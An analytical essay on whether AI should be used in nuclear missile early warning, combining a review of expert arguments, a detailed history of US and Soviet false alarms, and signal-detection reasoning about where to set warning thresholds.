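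The argument that people must check a detector because it occasionally makes mistakes applies to every detector, including those in service, but AI may be harder to check. Tamburrini points out that an image classifier may recognize a cat from scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person, who would look for whiskers and ears. Researchers have made small changes to images that caused such systems to mistake school buses for ostriches and a model turtle for a rifle. A crew can look for the mistakes it knows radar tends to make, but it may not know which mistakes to look for in an AI system. Tamburrini also thought in 2023 that the most successful AI systems could not do the logical and causal reasoning that a good explanation needs. Newer models can produce such reasoning, but a fluent explanation doesn't always accurately describe how the software reached its answer.

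The argument about time is weaker if the crew can check while it waits for something else. Radar confirmation of an intercontinental missile comes minutes after the satellite detection, so a check that fits into that interval adds no delay. The time spent checking would matter much more for a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast.

Other writers worry about the same problems but don't conclude that they are insoluble. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could lower the risk of escalation by giving leaders more time. But Messmer worries that crisis data are scarce and differ from peacetime data, and that nobody has settled what level of error is tolerable. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) records that attendees knew of no process or metrics for assessing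 proposals to expand AI in nuclear command and control. This supports the claim that nobody has yet worked out how to show that such a system is reliable enough, which is a more modest claim than Scharre's.

The skeptics have a new example from 2026. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, relays a CNN report in which unnamed sources said that the United States nearly attacked a Chinese ship because it believed the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes the intelligence report behind that belief as AI-generated and "entirely false". This was an intelligence failure, so it is not evidence of the error rate of software that sorts sensor data. But it is relevant to the warning chain as a whole. If NORAD weighs intelligence as heavily as a sensor, as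 Blair reported, a fabricated report could make a false alarm from one sensor look confirmed.

### Fewer mistakes than today's system

Nobody seems to have argued outright that AI for missile warning need only do better than what it replaces. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, came closest in August 2026, writing that if AI models can predict better than humans, "it's irresponsible not to use them". Peters was discussing how an adversary would react to an American strike. In one invented example, a model gives a 68 percent chance that China would answer an attack on its Hainan naval base with conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan. There is no record of such events against which to score the model or the experts, so it would be very hard to show that the model predicts better. Old and new warning software are easier to compare, at least on false alarms, because both can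 process the same tracks.

The Pentagon's 2026 request for bids comes close to adopting this standard, since it measures bidders against existing systems and no fixed limit is public. The argument for the standard is easy to make, even if no one has published it. Today's software and crews make mistakes, and a country that rejects a better system because it is imperfect keeps the worse one. On this reasoning, Scharre's list of self-driving car crashes is incomplete without the number of crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads. The comparison may also be easier to run than an absolute test, because showing that one system makes fewer errors than another on the same events does not require proving that its error rate is one in a million.

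The difficulty is choosing which errors to compare, because a buyer who compared only total false alarms could choose the more dangerous system. In the earlier case, there was one serious false alarm a year and 1 in 1,000 appeared on both infrared and radar, which gave about one double false alarm in 950 years. If a new fused system halved the number of false alarms but 1 in 100 of them appeared on both, it would produce a double false alarm about once in 200 years.

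A fair comparison would also have to include errors that people caught. Sankaran argues that individuals who distrusted their instruments, not better technology, prevented accidental nuclear confrontations. One example is Leonard Perroots, an American general who chose not to raise readiness in 1983 when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. If AI replaces some of that human judgment, the baseline is the combined performance of the old software and its operators, and the public record contains no figure for that.

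### What leaders do with an alarm

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the choice of technology matters much. His *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs how officers reacted when a faulty chip put false missile counts on their screens. Bomber headquarters ordered crews to start their engines even though it could see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40 a.m., but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference, the call that brings in senior officers.

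Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures mattered more than the hardware. If planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will shape both the checklists and the judgment of the people using them. But Podvig thinks AI could make doubts about an assessment harder to resolve, since a call to NORAD may not settle them if NORAD can't tell how the software produced the assessment.

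Podvig offers this reading tentatively and admits he has not reviewed the literature on AI. The 1980 case also supports the narrower conclusion that the procedures and the error rate both mattered. The procedures turned a bad message into an alert, but there would have been no alert without the bad message.

In *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues focus on the launch decision. They object to keeping the option of launching on warning, which they call "launch-under-attack". (Hays uses that term for waiting until the first detonations.) Planners set aside five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves about 25 for detection, assessment, informing the president and deciding. The coauthors expect machine learning to ease some of the time pressure but to perform poorly on rare events. A model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles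 might misclassify a new North Korean one, and the simulations that fill gaps in the data depend on fallible intelligence.

Their remedy is "decide-under-attack", which they credit to James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. The president could give a delayed order and cancel it if the warning proved false. They cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike, so the country would not need to launch immediately. Much of the argument depends on that result and on communications surviving well enough for someone to cancel the order.

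Launch posture could matter more than detector accuracy. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the number of serious false alarms a year multiplied by the chance that leaders launch on any one of them. Suppose there is one such alarm a year and the chance of a launch is 1 in 10,000. Software that removes 80 percent of the alarms cuts the yearly risk to 1 in 50,000. But the chance that leaders launch on an alarm may not stay the same. Falcone and colleagues note that a system which correctly reports "no attack" day after day will seem more accurate than it is. If leaders came to trust the rarer alarms more, and the chance of a launch rose to 1 in 2,000, the yearly risk would return to 1 in 10,000. Waiting for proof of an attack would directly reduce the chance of launching on a false alarm, whatever the detector's error rate.

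The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, also thinks the debate over human control is too narrow, but for different reasons. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published on September 17, 2026, Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the group, argued that human control means little if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments. Williams wants independent fail-safe reviews of whole nuclear systems. Unlike Podvig, Williams considers AI very different from earlier technology, and warns that governments may no longer be able to assume that they can adequately test and validate what they use. This view of testing is close to Scharre's. The group still sees possible benefits in using AI for warning, and its study from the year before, Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), lists "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities.

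Launch postures differ between countries and can change. Soviet procedure let leaders defer a launch order until nuclear detonations had confirmed the attack, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). China, by contrast, may be moving toward launch on warning, a policy shift that Gebara (2026) described in written testimony to Congress in April 2026. Engineers who build a detector do not control launch policy, but as long as a president may launch on sensor evidence, they need to know how often that evidence will be wrong.

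### The disputed facts

None of these people seems to have publicly changed sides by the end of 2026. Some of their disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of a missed attack a country should accept to avoid a mistaken war. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence could at least narrow:

- How often have warning systems failed, and did the errors start in the sensors, the software or the procedures?
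- How low would each error rate have to be, given what leaders would do with an alarm?
- Can any practical amount of testing or simulation show that a system achieves those rates?
- Would rates measured in peacetime hold during a nuclear attack?
- Does AI make fewer errors than current software and analysts on the same events, and do its errors more often affect both sensors?
- Can crews catch the software's mistakes in less time than it saves them?
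- Would enough weapons and communications survive a first strike for leaders to wait for proof?

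## What the American and Soviet records show

The fullest public count of American missile warning alarms comes from an Air Force letter of February 1984, which Marsh used for the thesis on accidental war. The letter lists the conference calls that NORAD logged over seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
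| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

### What NORAD was counting

Besides reconfigured sensors, the routine conferences covered anything a sensor picked up that was neither threatening nor ambiguous, according to Hart and Goldwater. Marsh adds that NORAD recorded every launch it detected, including tests that intelligence had announced in advance. Most of these calls were not false alarms, because nobody had reported a threatening launch. They are easy to misreport as false alarms because there are thousands of them, their name contains the word "missile" and none involved an attack. It would be wrong to say that the United States had 3,815 false nuclear alarms in 1980, because that total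 includes test flights and sensor adjustments.

The next column counts calls about detections that might have threatened North America. These calls rose sixfold in seven years. Marsh attributes the growth in missile displays to newer and more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff changing the criteria for convening a conference. Because all three changed at once, the trend is weak evidence of whether the system was making more mistakes.

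The six threat assessment conferences come closest to a count of serious false alarms. Marsh divided six by six to get a rate of one a year, although the table covers seven years. The small sample matters more than this error. If such conferences occur at random at a steady average rate, six in seven years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9 a year.

The rate probably wasn't steady, since all six fall between 1978 and 1980. Had they continued at two a year, the chance of none in the next three years would have been about 1 in 400. Marsh credits greater care after the alarms of 1980, but also says procedure changed so that if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault instead of convening the next conference. The same fault could therefore have occurred in 1982 without adding to the count. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone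 Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental research institute, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 but triggered no alert measures.

The table also seems incomplete for the years it covers. On June 21, 1978, the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer error in a North Dakota radar's system. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported it to Brzezinski the same day. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that it was the third such call that year, but the table gives two for all of 1978. Odom and NORAD may have used different definitions, but neither source explains the difference.

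The records of computer and communication errors have a larger gap. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD kept none before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that the equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year.

### The four conferences of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater list the threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 with their causes, and declassified memos fill in much of the detail.

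At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon's command center phoned Odom. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that, under the rules, the duty officer should have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was a rocket body in a low orbit, about to fall back to Earth.

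On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a mass attack got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at bomber headquarters and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was not real, while *November 9, 1979*, an entry on an Air Force history site, gives eight. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. The president was not aboard.

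According to the National Security Archive, software under test had somehow passed its data to the live display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Brown nevertheless told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible.

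Less than four months later, test data was treated as real twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, software at a West Coast radar that was not yet in service identified a simulated target as real. On March 6, a satellite ground station in Australia transmitted test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position. Crews immediately recognized both errors and went no further than a missile display conference, so neither event is among the six.

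The next threat assessment conference, on March 15, 1980, concerned real missiles. A Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four launches by Hart and Goldwater's count, or two by Odom's. For one missile, the computed "fan" of places where it might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) thought that the officers might have avoided the call, but that convening it was prudent.

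The last of the four was the chip failure of June 3, 1980. NORAD sent the other command posts a continuous message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of those zeros with 2s at random, so different command posts received warnings of different attacks. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, and they could see no missiles when bomber headquarters called to ask about them.

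The chip seems to have caused three alarms in ten days. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, reports a smaller one on May 28. The third came on June 6, while NORAD was running the same computer configuration to find the fault. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the information was almost identical to that of June 3 and that some bomber crews again started their engines, but that this time nobody convened a threat assessment conference. The column of six therefore includes the June 3 alarm but not the June 6 one. The diagnosis is also a little uncertain, since Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests.

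At least some of the serious alarms started at the sensors. Marsh states that no sensor site saw any sign of a launch, but Hart and Goldwater's account contradicts this. Marsh's statement fits November 1979 and June 1980, but it cannot be right for October 1979, when the radar itself generated the false report, or for March 1980, when the missiles were real. Hart and Goldwater investigated within months and Odom wrote within a day of each event, so their version deserves more weight.

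### Soviet alarms and the launch procedure

The Soviet evidence is thinner. Podvig assembled it in 2025 from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since documents on the incidents are virtually nonexistent.

The danger of a Soviet false alarm depended on what would have followed it. In peacetime, the launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. If the General Staff received and validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a call among the political and military leaders. They could then use their portable terminals to send a "preliminary command", which enabled the communication channels to carry a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders would still have to decide whether to retaliate.

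Podvig attributes this design partly to geography. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had very little time to act on radar warning. Satellites could confirm an attack but could not give them more time to decide. The procedure technically permitted a launch on sensor data alone, but Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would have considered that extremely risky.

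Two of the known alarms came from training and calibration data. On January 13, 1978, during a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode to show off the system, without telling anyone higher up. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, the system processed an American missile trajectory that crews used for calibration as a real one. Neither alarm triggered the launch procedure.

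The alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged false came on September 26, 1983, nine months after the Soviet military formally accepted the satellite system for service. An algorithm reported one American missile launch and then several more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual image showed no launch. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

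Podvig considers the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerated. The alarm had apparently already gone up the chain of command automatically, as others did fairly regularly, and there is no sign that the General Staff was preparing to act on it. If it had acted, the most it could have obtained in the circumstances was the preliminary command.

Podvig is also skeptical about the incident of January 25, 1995, when a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway toward the North Pole. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than any launched from that site before. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear terminal during the incident. No disinterested source has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the terminal to him the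 day after the launch.

Podvig's argument from procedure is persuasive, since both stories are usually told without the steps between an alarm and a launch. His argument from silence is weaker. He is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but even the much better documented American record had gaps. For example, the public did not know about the alarm of May 28, 1980, until the National Security Archive posted the documents in 2012.

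Podvig also credits the system's poor reputation. Soviet operators knew it was unreliable and tended to read odd signals as malfunctions.

### Where the errors began

The table sorts these alarms by cause and adds one from 1960. According to the National Security Archive, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon that year and generated a report of a missile attack. A "better detector" here means software that classifies sensor data more accurately.

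| Alarm | What happened | Kind of cause | Would a better detector have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960, US | Radar echoes from the moon | Natural signal | Probably |
| January 1978, USSR | Training data during a demonstration | Human procedure | No |
| June 1978, US | Computer mistake in a radar system | Processing fault | Unclear |
| March 1979, USSR | Calibration data processed as real | Human procedure | No |
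| October 1979, US | Rocket body falling from orbit | Real rocket misjudged | Probably |
| November 1979, US | Test scenario in the live display | Processing fault during a test | No |
| March 5, 1980, US | Simulated target taken for a real one | Processing fault | No |
| March 6, 1980, US | Switch in the wrong position | Human procedure | No |
| March 15, 1980, US | Soviet test with an odd predicted path | Real rocket misjudged | Probably |
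| May 28, June 3 and June 6, 1980, US | Faulty chip | Communication fault | No |
| September 1983, USSR | Misprocessed signal in difficult lighting | Natural signal | Probably |
| January 1995, Russia | Norwegian research rocket | Real rocket misjudged | Perhaps |

A better detector would probably have prevented four of these fourteen alarms and might have prevented two more. In 1995, the radar correctly detected the launch of a large rocket. A quicker estimate of the rocket's path might have helped, but the operators mainly lacked Norway's notice of the launch.

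The other eight alarms did not come from misreading a sensor. The chip inserted its 2s after the analysis was finished. The November 1979 test scenario simulated a mass attack, so a perfect classifier would have reported one if it had received the scenario as live data. In both cases, officers found the error by comparing NORAD's display with data straight from the sensors. Software could make that comparison too, but testers would have to validate that software separately from the detector.

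These proportions don't carry over directly to a system that uses machine learning. The fourteen alarms are the ones that got past the crews or that somebody happened to document. Crews dismissed far more natural signals every year at the display conference level, which may be why so few are on the list. If software took over that sorting and did it worse, detector errors could become the main cause of serious alarms.

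### From false alarms to the risk of war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott's 50 percent estimate for a long crisis under launch on warning depends heavily on which alarms are counted. At the table's average rate, a crisis would have to last almost ten months for an even chance of a threat assessment conference. At the 1978–1980 rate, it would have to last about four months. An even chance of a display conference on a possible threat would take one day at the 1983 rate.

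Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey's earlier 1984 simulation counted every possible-threat conference as a false alarm. Marsh follows NORAD in counting a false alarm only when a display shows missiles heading for territory the United States defends and there are no such missiles. Marsh is right on this point, because most of the 999 possible-threat conferences ended before any senior officer had to join. Marsh's thesis predates the 1986 estimate, so it does not address that figure directly.

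But in Sennott and Crissey's model, war starts only when an alarm outlasts the time to decide, so the risk depends on how long alarms last. The June 1978 conference lasted seven minutes, the March 1980 conference five, and the November 1979 alarm six to eight. In Marsh's own timeline for a missile launched from a submarine 1,000 miles offshore, the president has at most about three minutes to decide, and possibly none, so alarms this long could easily outlast the time available.

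The weaker assumption is that leaders launch when time runs out. In October 1979, an alarm was still unresolved as the predicted impact approached, and the passing time made the duty officer less inclined to escalate. Officers might react differently in a crisis. The seven years in the table include the tense autumn of 1983, when NORAD convened no threat assessment conference, but nothing like the Cuban missile crisis. The records therefore neither support the 50 percent figure nor rule it out.

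Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, warned that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. The table allows a rough estimate of how often such a coincidence might occur. If each of the 255 possible-threat conferences of 1983 lasted ten minutes, which is a guess, one was in progress about 0.5 percent of the time. With one serious computer error a year, an error would coincide with a suspicious sensor reading about once in 200 years, while Marsh calculated 19,000 years for two independent serious false alarms. Most such coincidences would be harmless because the two reports would show different launch points and destinations for the missiles. Still, warning systems detect real launches every week, so a false alarm has more chances to look confirmed than Marsh's calculation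 allows for.

### Missed launches and the years after 1984

None of these records gives a missed-detection rate or shows how often a correct detection came too late, though Marsh's timeline suggests that this could happen. In that example, a submarine-launched missile flies for 12 minutes, and a second type of sensor confirms it between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. Carrying out a launch order takes at least three minutes. If confirmation came at 9.5 minutes, a president would have only 2.5 minutes left, too few to launch before impact, even though every sensor had worked.

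False alarms can also cause missed detections. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts on June 3, 1980, even after officers had decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The crews had just learned to distrust their displays, and nobody has published a test of how they would have responded.

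There seem to be no public yearly counts for the years after 1984. The Soviet record may also be a poor guide to Russia today. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig doubts that the underlying procedure has changed much but says a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

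NORAD's conference logs since 1984, with the cause and duration of each alarm, would show how often the system has failed and where the errors began. The logs would need to include faults that crews caught before anyone convened a conference, because otherwise a change in procedure could again look like an improvement in the equipment. For missed detections, the most useful evidence would be a list of foreign test launches known from other sources, showing whether and when the warning system reported each one. The United States has watched such tests for decades and presumably has the data for this.

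## Where to set the warning threshold

Better logs would show how often the warning system errs, but not how many errors to accept. The *warning threshold* is the strength of evidence at which a system or crew issues a report. Operators can raise it to reduce any detector's false alarms, but they will then miss more real attacks, so the same detector has a different pair of error rates at each threshold.

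### Two overlapping curves

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study signals in noisy communication channels. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates it with a person on a foggy street deciding whether somebody is approaching. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of cologne add up to a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies from night to night even if the street is always empty. Over many nights, its values form one bell curve when the street is empty and another, at higher values, when somebody is there. The person answers yes whenever the number exceeds a fixed threshold.

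In missile warning, one curve shows the scores of harmless events and the other shows the scores of real attacks. The false alarm rate per event is the share of the harmless curve above the threshold, and the missed-detection rate is the share of the attack curve below it. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, measures how well the detector separates attacks from harmless events, and moving the threshold doesn't change it.

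Suppose the peaks are six standard deviations apart, at 0 for harmless events and 6 for attacks. The last column assumes 3,000 harmless events a year, as in the earlier examples.

| Threshold | False alarms per harmless event | Attacks missed | Average false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.135 percent | 0.135 percent | 4 a year |
| 4 | 0.003 percent | 2.3 percent | 1 in 11 years |
| 5 | 0.00003 percent | 16 percent | 1 in 1,200 years |

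Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cuts false alarms by a factor of about 4,700, but the system then misses roughly one attack in six. Lowering both rates at once would require a better detector.

These figures hold only if the scores of harmless events follow a bell curve far into its tail, and they probably don't. A high threshold does little to stop faults that imitate an attack. For example, the test scenario that reached NORAD's live display in 1979 looked just like an attack, so no reasonable threshold would have stopped it. If even 1 harmless event in 100,000 produced attack-like scores, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 would cut false alarms by a factor of about 5 instead of 110, while misses would still rise from 2.3 to 16 percent.

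The names of the errors can also cause confusion. Landy follows the usual statistical convention, in which a false alarm is a "Type I error" and a miss is a "Type II error", but *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* reverses the labels. A contract that capped "Type I errors" without defining them could limit the wrong kind of error.

### The cost of each error

One way to choose a threshold is to compare what the two errors cost. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is the probability of an attack, given the evidence, times the cost of a miss. If it reports, the expected cost is the probability that there is no attack times the cost of a false alarm. Reporting is better when silence has the higher expected cost, which means when the odds of an attack exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the prior odds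 times the likelihood ratio, so the system should report when:

[P(*A*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *N*)] > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The cost of each error is how much worse it is than the correct response in the same situation. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the rule by minimizing the average cost over all ways of dividing the evidence into "report" and "don't report". The best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, and the base rate and costs affect only the value of that threshold. People who disagree about the costs could therefore use the same detector with different thresholds.

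A high threshold suits the rarity of attacks, but the harm from missing one is a reason to lower it. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners, who almost never see a bomb but must not miss one. Landy also cites research suggesting that people are bad at choosing a threshold when what they are looking for is very rare. That is some reason to work out the threshold in advance instead of leaving it to a crew's instinct.

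In the peacetime example, about one event in 3 million was an attack. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the evidence would have to be 3 million times more likely under attack than without one to justify a warning. For the curves above, that puts the threshold at 5.5, where the system misses 30 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm about once in 16,000 years. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 4.3, where the system would miss 5 percent of attacks and give a false alarm about every 46 years.

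Machine learning software often weighs false alarms against missed attacks in a way that nobody consciously chose. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) explains that standard classifiers choose whichever class has a probability above one half, which is the best threshold only if both errors are equally harmful. A cost-sensitive classifier instead reports an attack when its probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the classifier should report an attack at a probability of about 0.1 percent.

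### Fixing one error and minimizing the other

The cost rule requires a base rate that nobody knows and costs that nobody has agreed on. The Neyman-Pearson rule requires neither. It sets a maximum for one error rate and makes the other as low as possible. For example, if a government allowed one false alarm in 1,200 years, it would have to accept a missed-detection rate of 16 percent with the illustrative detector.

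This makes the rule attractive for a contract, since testers don't have to agree on how likely war is. But setting a maximum still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, that maximum is the best choice only if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance is 1 in 100, a miss need only be about twice as bad. Officials who set a maximum without doing this calculation may not realize how they have weighed misses against false alarms.

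Developers also cannot guarantee that a trained classifier's true error rate stays below the maximum, because they observe only its errors on a sample. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) therefore aims for a limit that holds with high probability. *Imbalanced classification* warns against adjusting the threshold until the sample error rate exactly equals the maximum, because the true rate would then be too high roughly half the time. It instead describes ranking the scores of sample events and choosing a stricter cutoff, which leaves a margin but also increases misses.

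In 1969, Turner instead fixed the missed-detection rate, using a hypothetical specification that required at least a 95 percent chance of warning of a 20-missile attack. Turner argued that raising this to 99 percent would hardly strengthen deterrence, because an attacker facing odds of 19 to 1 against surprise would either be deterred already or attack anyway. Turner left open whether 80 percent would be enough. The argument covers only deterrence, not the value of warning in saving forces and lives once an attack has started.

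### One system, several thresholds

The harm a false alarm does depends on what people do in response. Turner imagined a low-level message that alerts the forces, an intermediate one that sends bombers into the air, and a top-level one that triggers launch on warning. Each has its own tolerable false-warning rate. The two false warnings a year in Turner's specification applied only to messages that alert forces, and anything more serious required further confirmation.

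The table applies the cost rule to three responses, using the detector whose curves are six standard deviations apart and the peacetime base rate. The cost ratios are invented.

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | False alarms | Attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert bomber crews | 1,000,000 to 1 | 3.2 | 2 a year | 0.2 percent |
| Send bombers into the air | 1,000 to 1 | 4.3 | 1 in 46 years | 5 percent |
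| Advise the president that an attack is under way | 1 to 1 | 5.5 | 1 in 16,000 years | 30 percent |

The system's error rates change with the threshold, so a single pair could not describe it. A vendor who quoted the false alarm rate from the bottom row and the missed-detection rate from the top row would be combining rates that the system doesn't achieve at any one threshold.

The American system had different thresholds for different responses in 1980, and Hart and Goldwater show that the lowest was very low. The duty officer at bomber headquarters had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of an attack, so a faulty chip was enough to make crews start their engines. After the June alarms, the officer had to compare NORAD's message with data straight from the sensors under most conditions. That raised the evidence required to alert the force and probably added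 only seconds.

Some responses also continued after the evidence for them had gone, so a threshold for starting a response is not much use without a rule for stopping it. On June 3, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident. The conference automatically led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

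An attacker can exploit a high threshold as well. Turner's system warned when it counted 11 launches in five minutes, and it had a 70 percent chance of detecting each launch. By Turner's formulas, requiring 12 would reduce false warnings from two a year to about one every three years, but raise the chance of missing a 20-missile attack from 5 to 11 percent. With better sensors, planners might be tempted to raise the count to 19, and an enemy could then launch 18 missiles without triggering a warning. Turner therefore preferred the lowest threshold that keeps false warnings tolerable.

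### Assured warning and the second button press

Under the instruction Hayes analyzes, US forces abroad get "assured" warning, which means accepting more false reports in exchange for speed. Strategic warning, however, must be "unambiguous".

The harm from each type of error and the base rate of attacks together support a lower threshold for regional warning than for strategic warning. In a regional war, a false alarm may send troops into shelters for a few minutes, while a missed missile can kill them. Attacks are also much more common in a regional war, so both factors favor a low threshold. In strategic warning the two factors conflict, and a false alarm could itself contribute to a nuclear war.

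Regional warning crews also have a safeguard against accidental releases. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with one action. USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) contains the same rule and exception, so the policy was at least seven years old when the 2011 instruction repeated it.

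The two-action rule guards against pressing a button by mistake. It doesn't change how much evidence a report needs, and the same operator can take both actions. Dropping the rule probably saves a second or two, which seems a small gain for removing a check when an accidental report would do the most harm. The rule covers regional reports, and the released text doesn't show whether strategic crews have a similar exception.

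Regional and strategic warning are partly connected. The same station at Buckley processes satellite data for both and sends the results over different networks. Hayes worries that regional errors could now reach the global system within seconds or minutes. Machine learning could add another connection if developers trained a model on past regional reports and then adapted it for strategic use. They might carry over a threshold that suits troops who only need to take cover.

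The official error categories would not reveal a badly chosen threshold. A missed missile counts as a "mission failure" only if it met the release criteria, so if the criteria are too strict, a real missile can go unreported without counting as a failure. In 2004, a "false report" was one that both failed to meet the criteria and described something that never happened, but by 2011 either condition was enough. Unless crews ignored the wording, this change could have increased their recorded false reports even if their performance stayed the same.

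### Confirmation rules in a crisis

A crisis makes an attack more likely, which lowers the threshold that minimizes expected harm. In the crisis week with a 1 percent chance of attack, that threshold falls from 5.5 to 4.4 if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. Misses drop from 30 to 6 percent, but each event becomes about 200 times more likely to cause a false alarm. Leaders are also more likely to act on a false alarm in a crisis, which makes it more harmful. If that harm rose 500-fold, as the odds of attack did in this example, the threshold should not move.

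*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives the best public account of how NORAD would respond to a warning, drawing largely on Bruce Blair's earlier research. In calm periods, a satellite detection confirmed by a radar normally leads to a threat assessment conference. If more than one radar site confirms it, NORAD reports high confidence, and only then would a missile attack conference normally bring in the president. In a crisis, NORAD needs a positive indication from only one type of sensor to report high confidence.

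In a crisis, NORAD counts an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, because an attacker might well begin by blinding the warning system. Barrett illustrates the difficulty of interpreting an outage with a hypothetical case in which a Russian satellite detects flares over American missile fields, then goes silent because debris hit it. Its operators cannot tell whether the cause was debris or sabotage.

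Treating an outage like a detection seems hard to justify statistically. Suppose an enemy would disable a sensor in half of all attacks, and ordinary faults have a 1 percent chance of disabling it in any period. An outage then has a likelihood ratio of 50, compared with 990 for a detection by the illustrative sensor used earlier. An outage should make commanders more suspicious, but it is about 20 times weaker as evidence than a detection.

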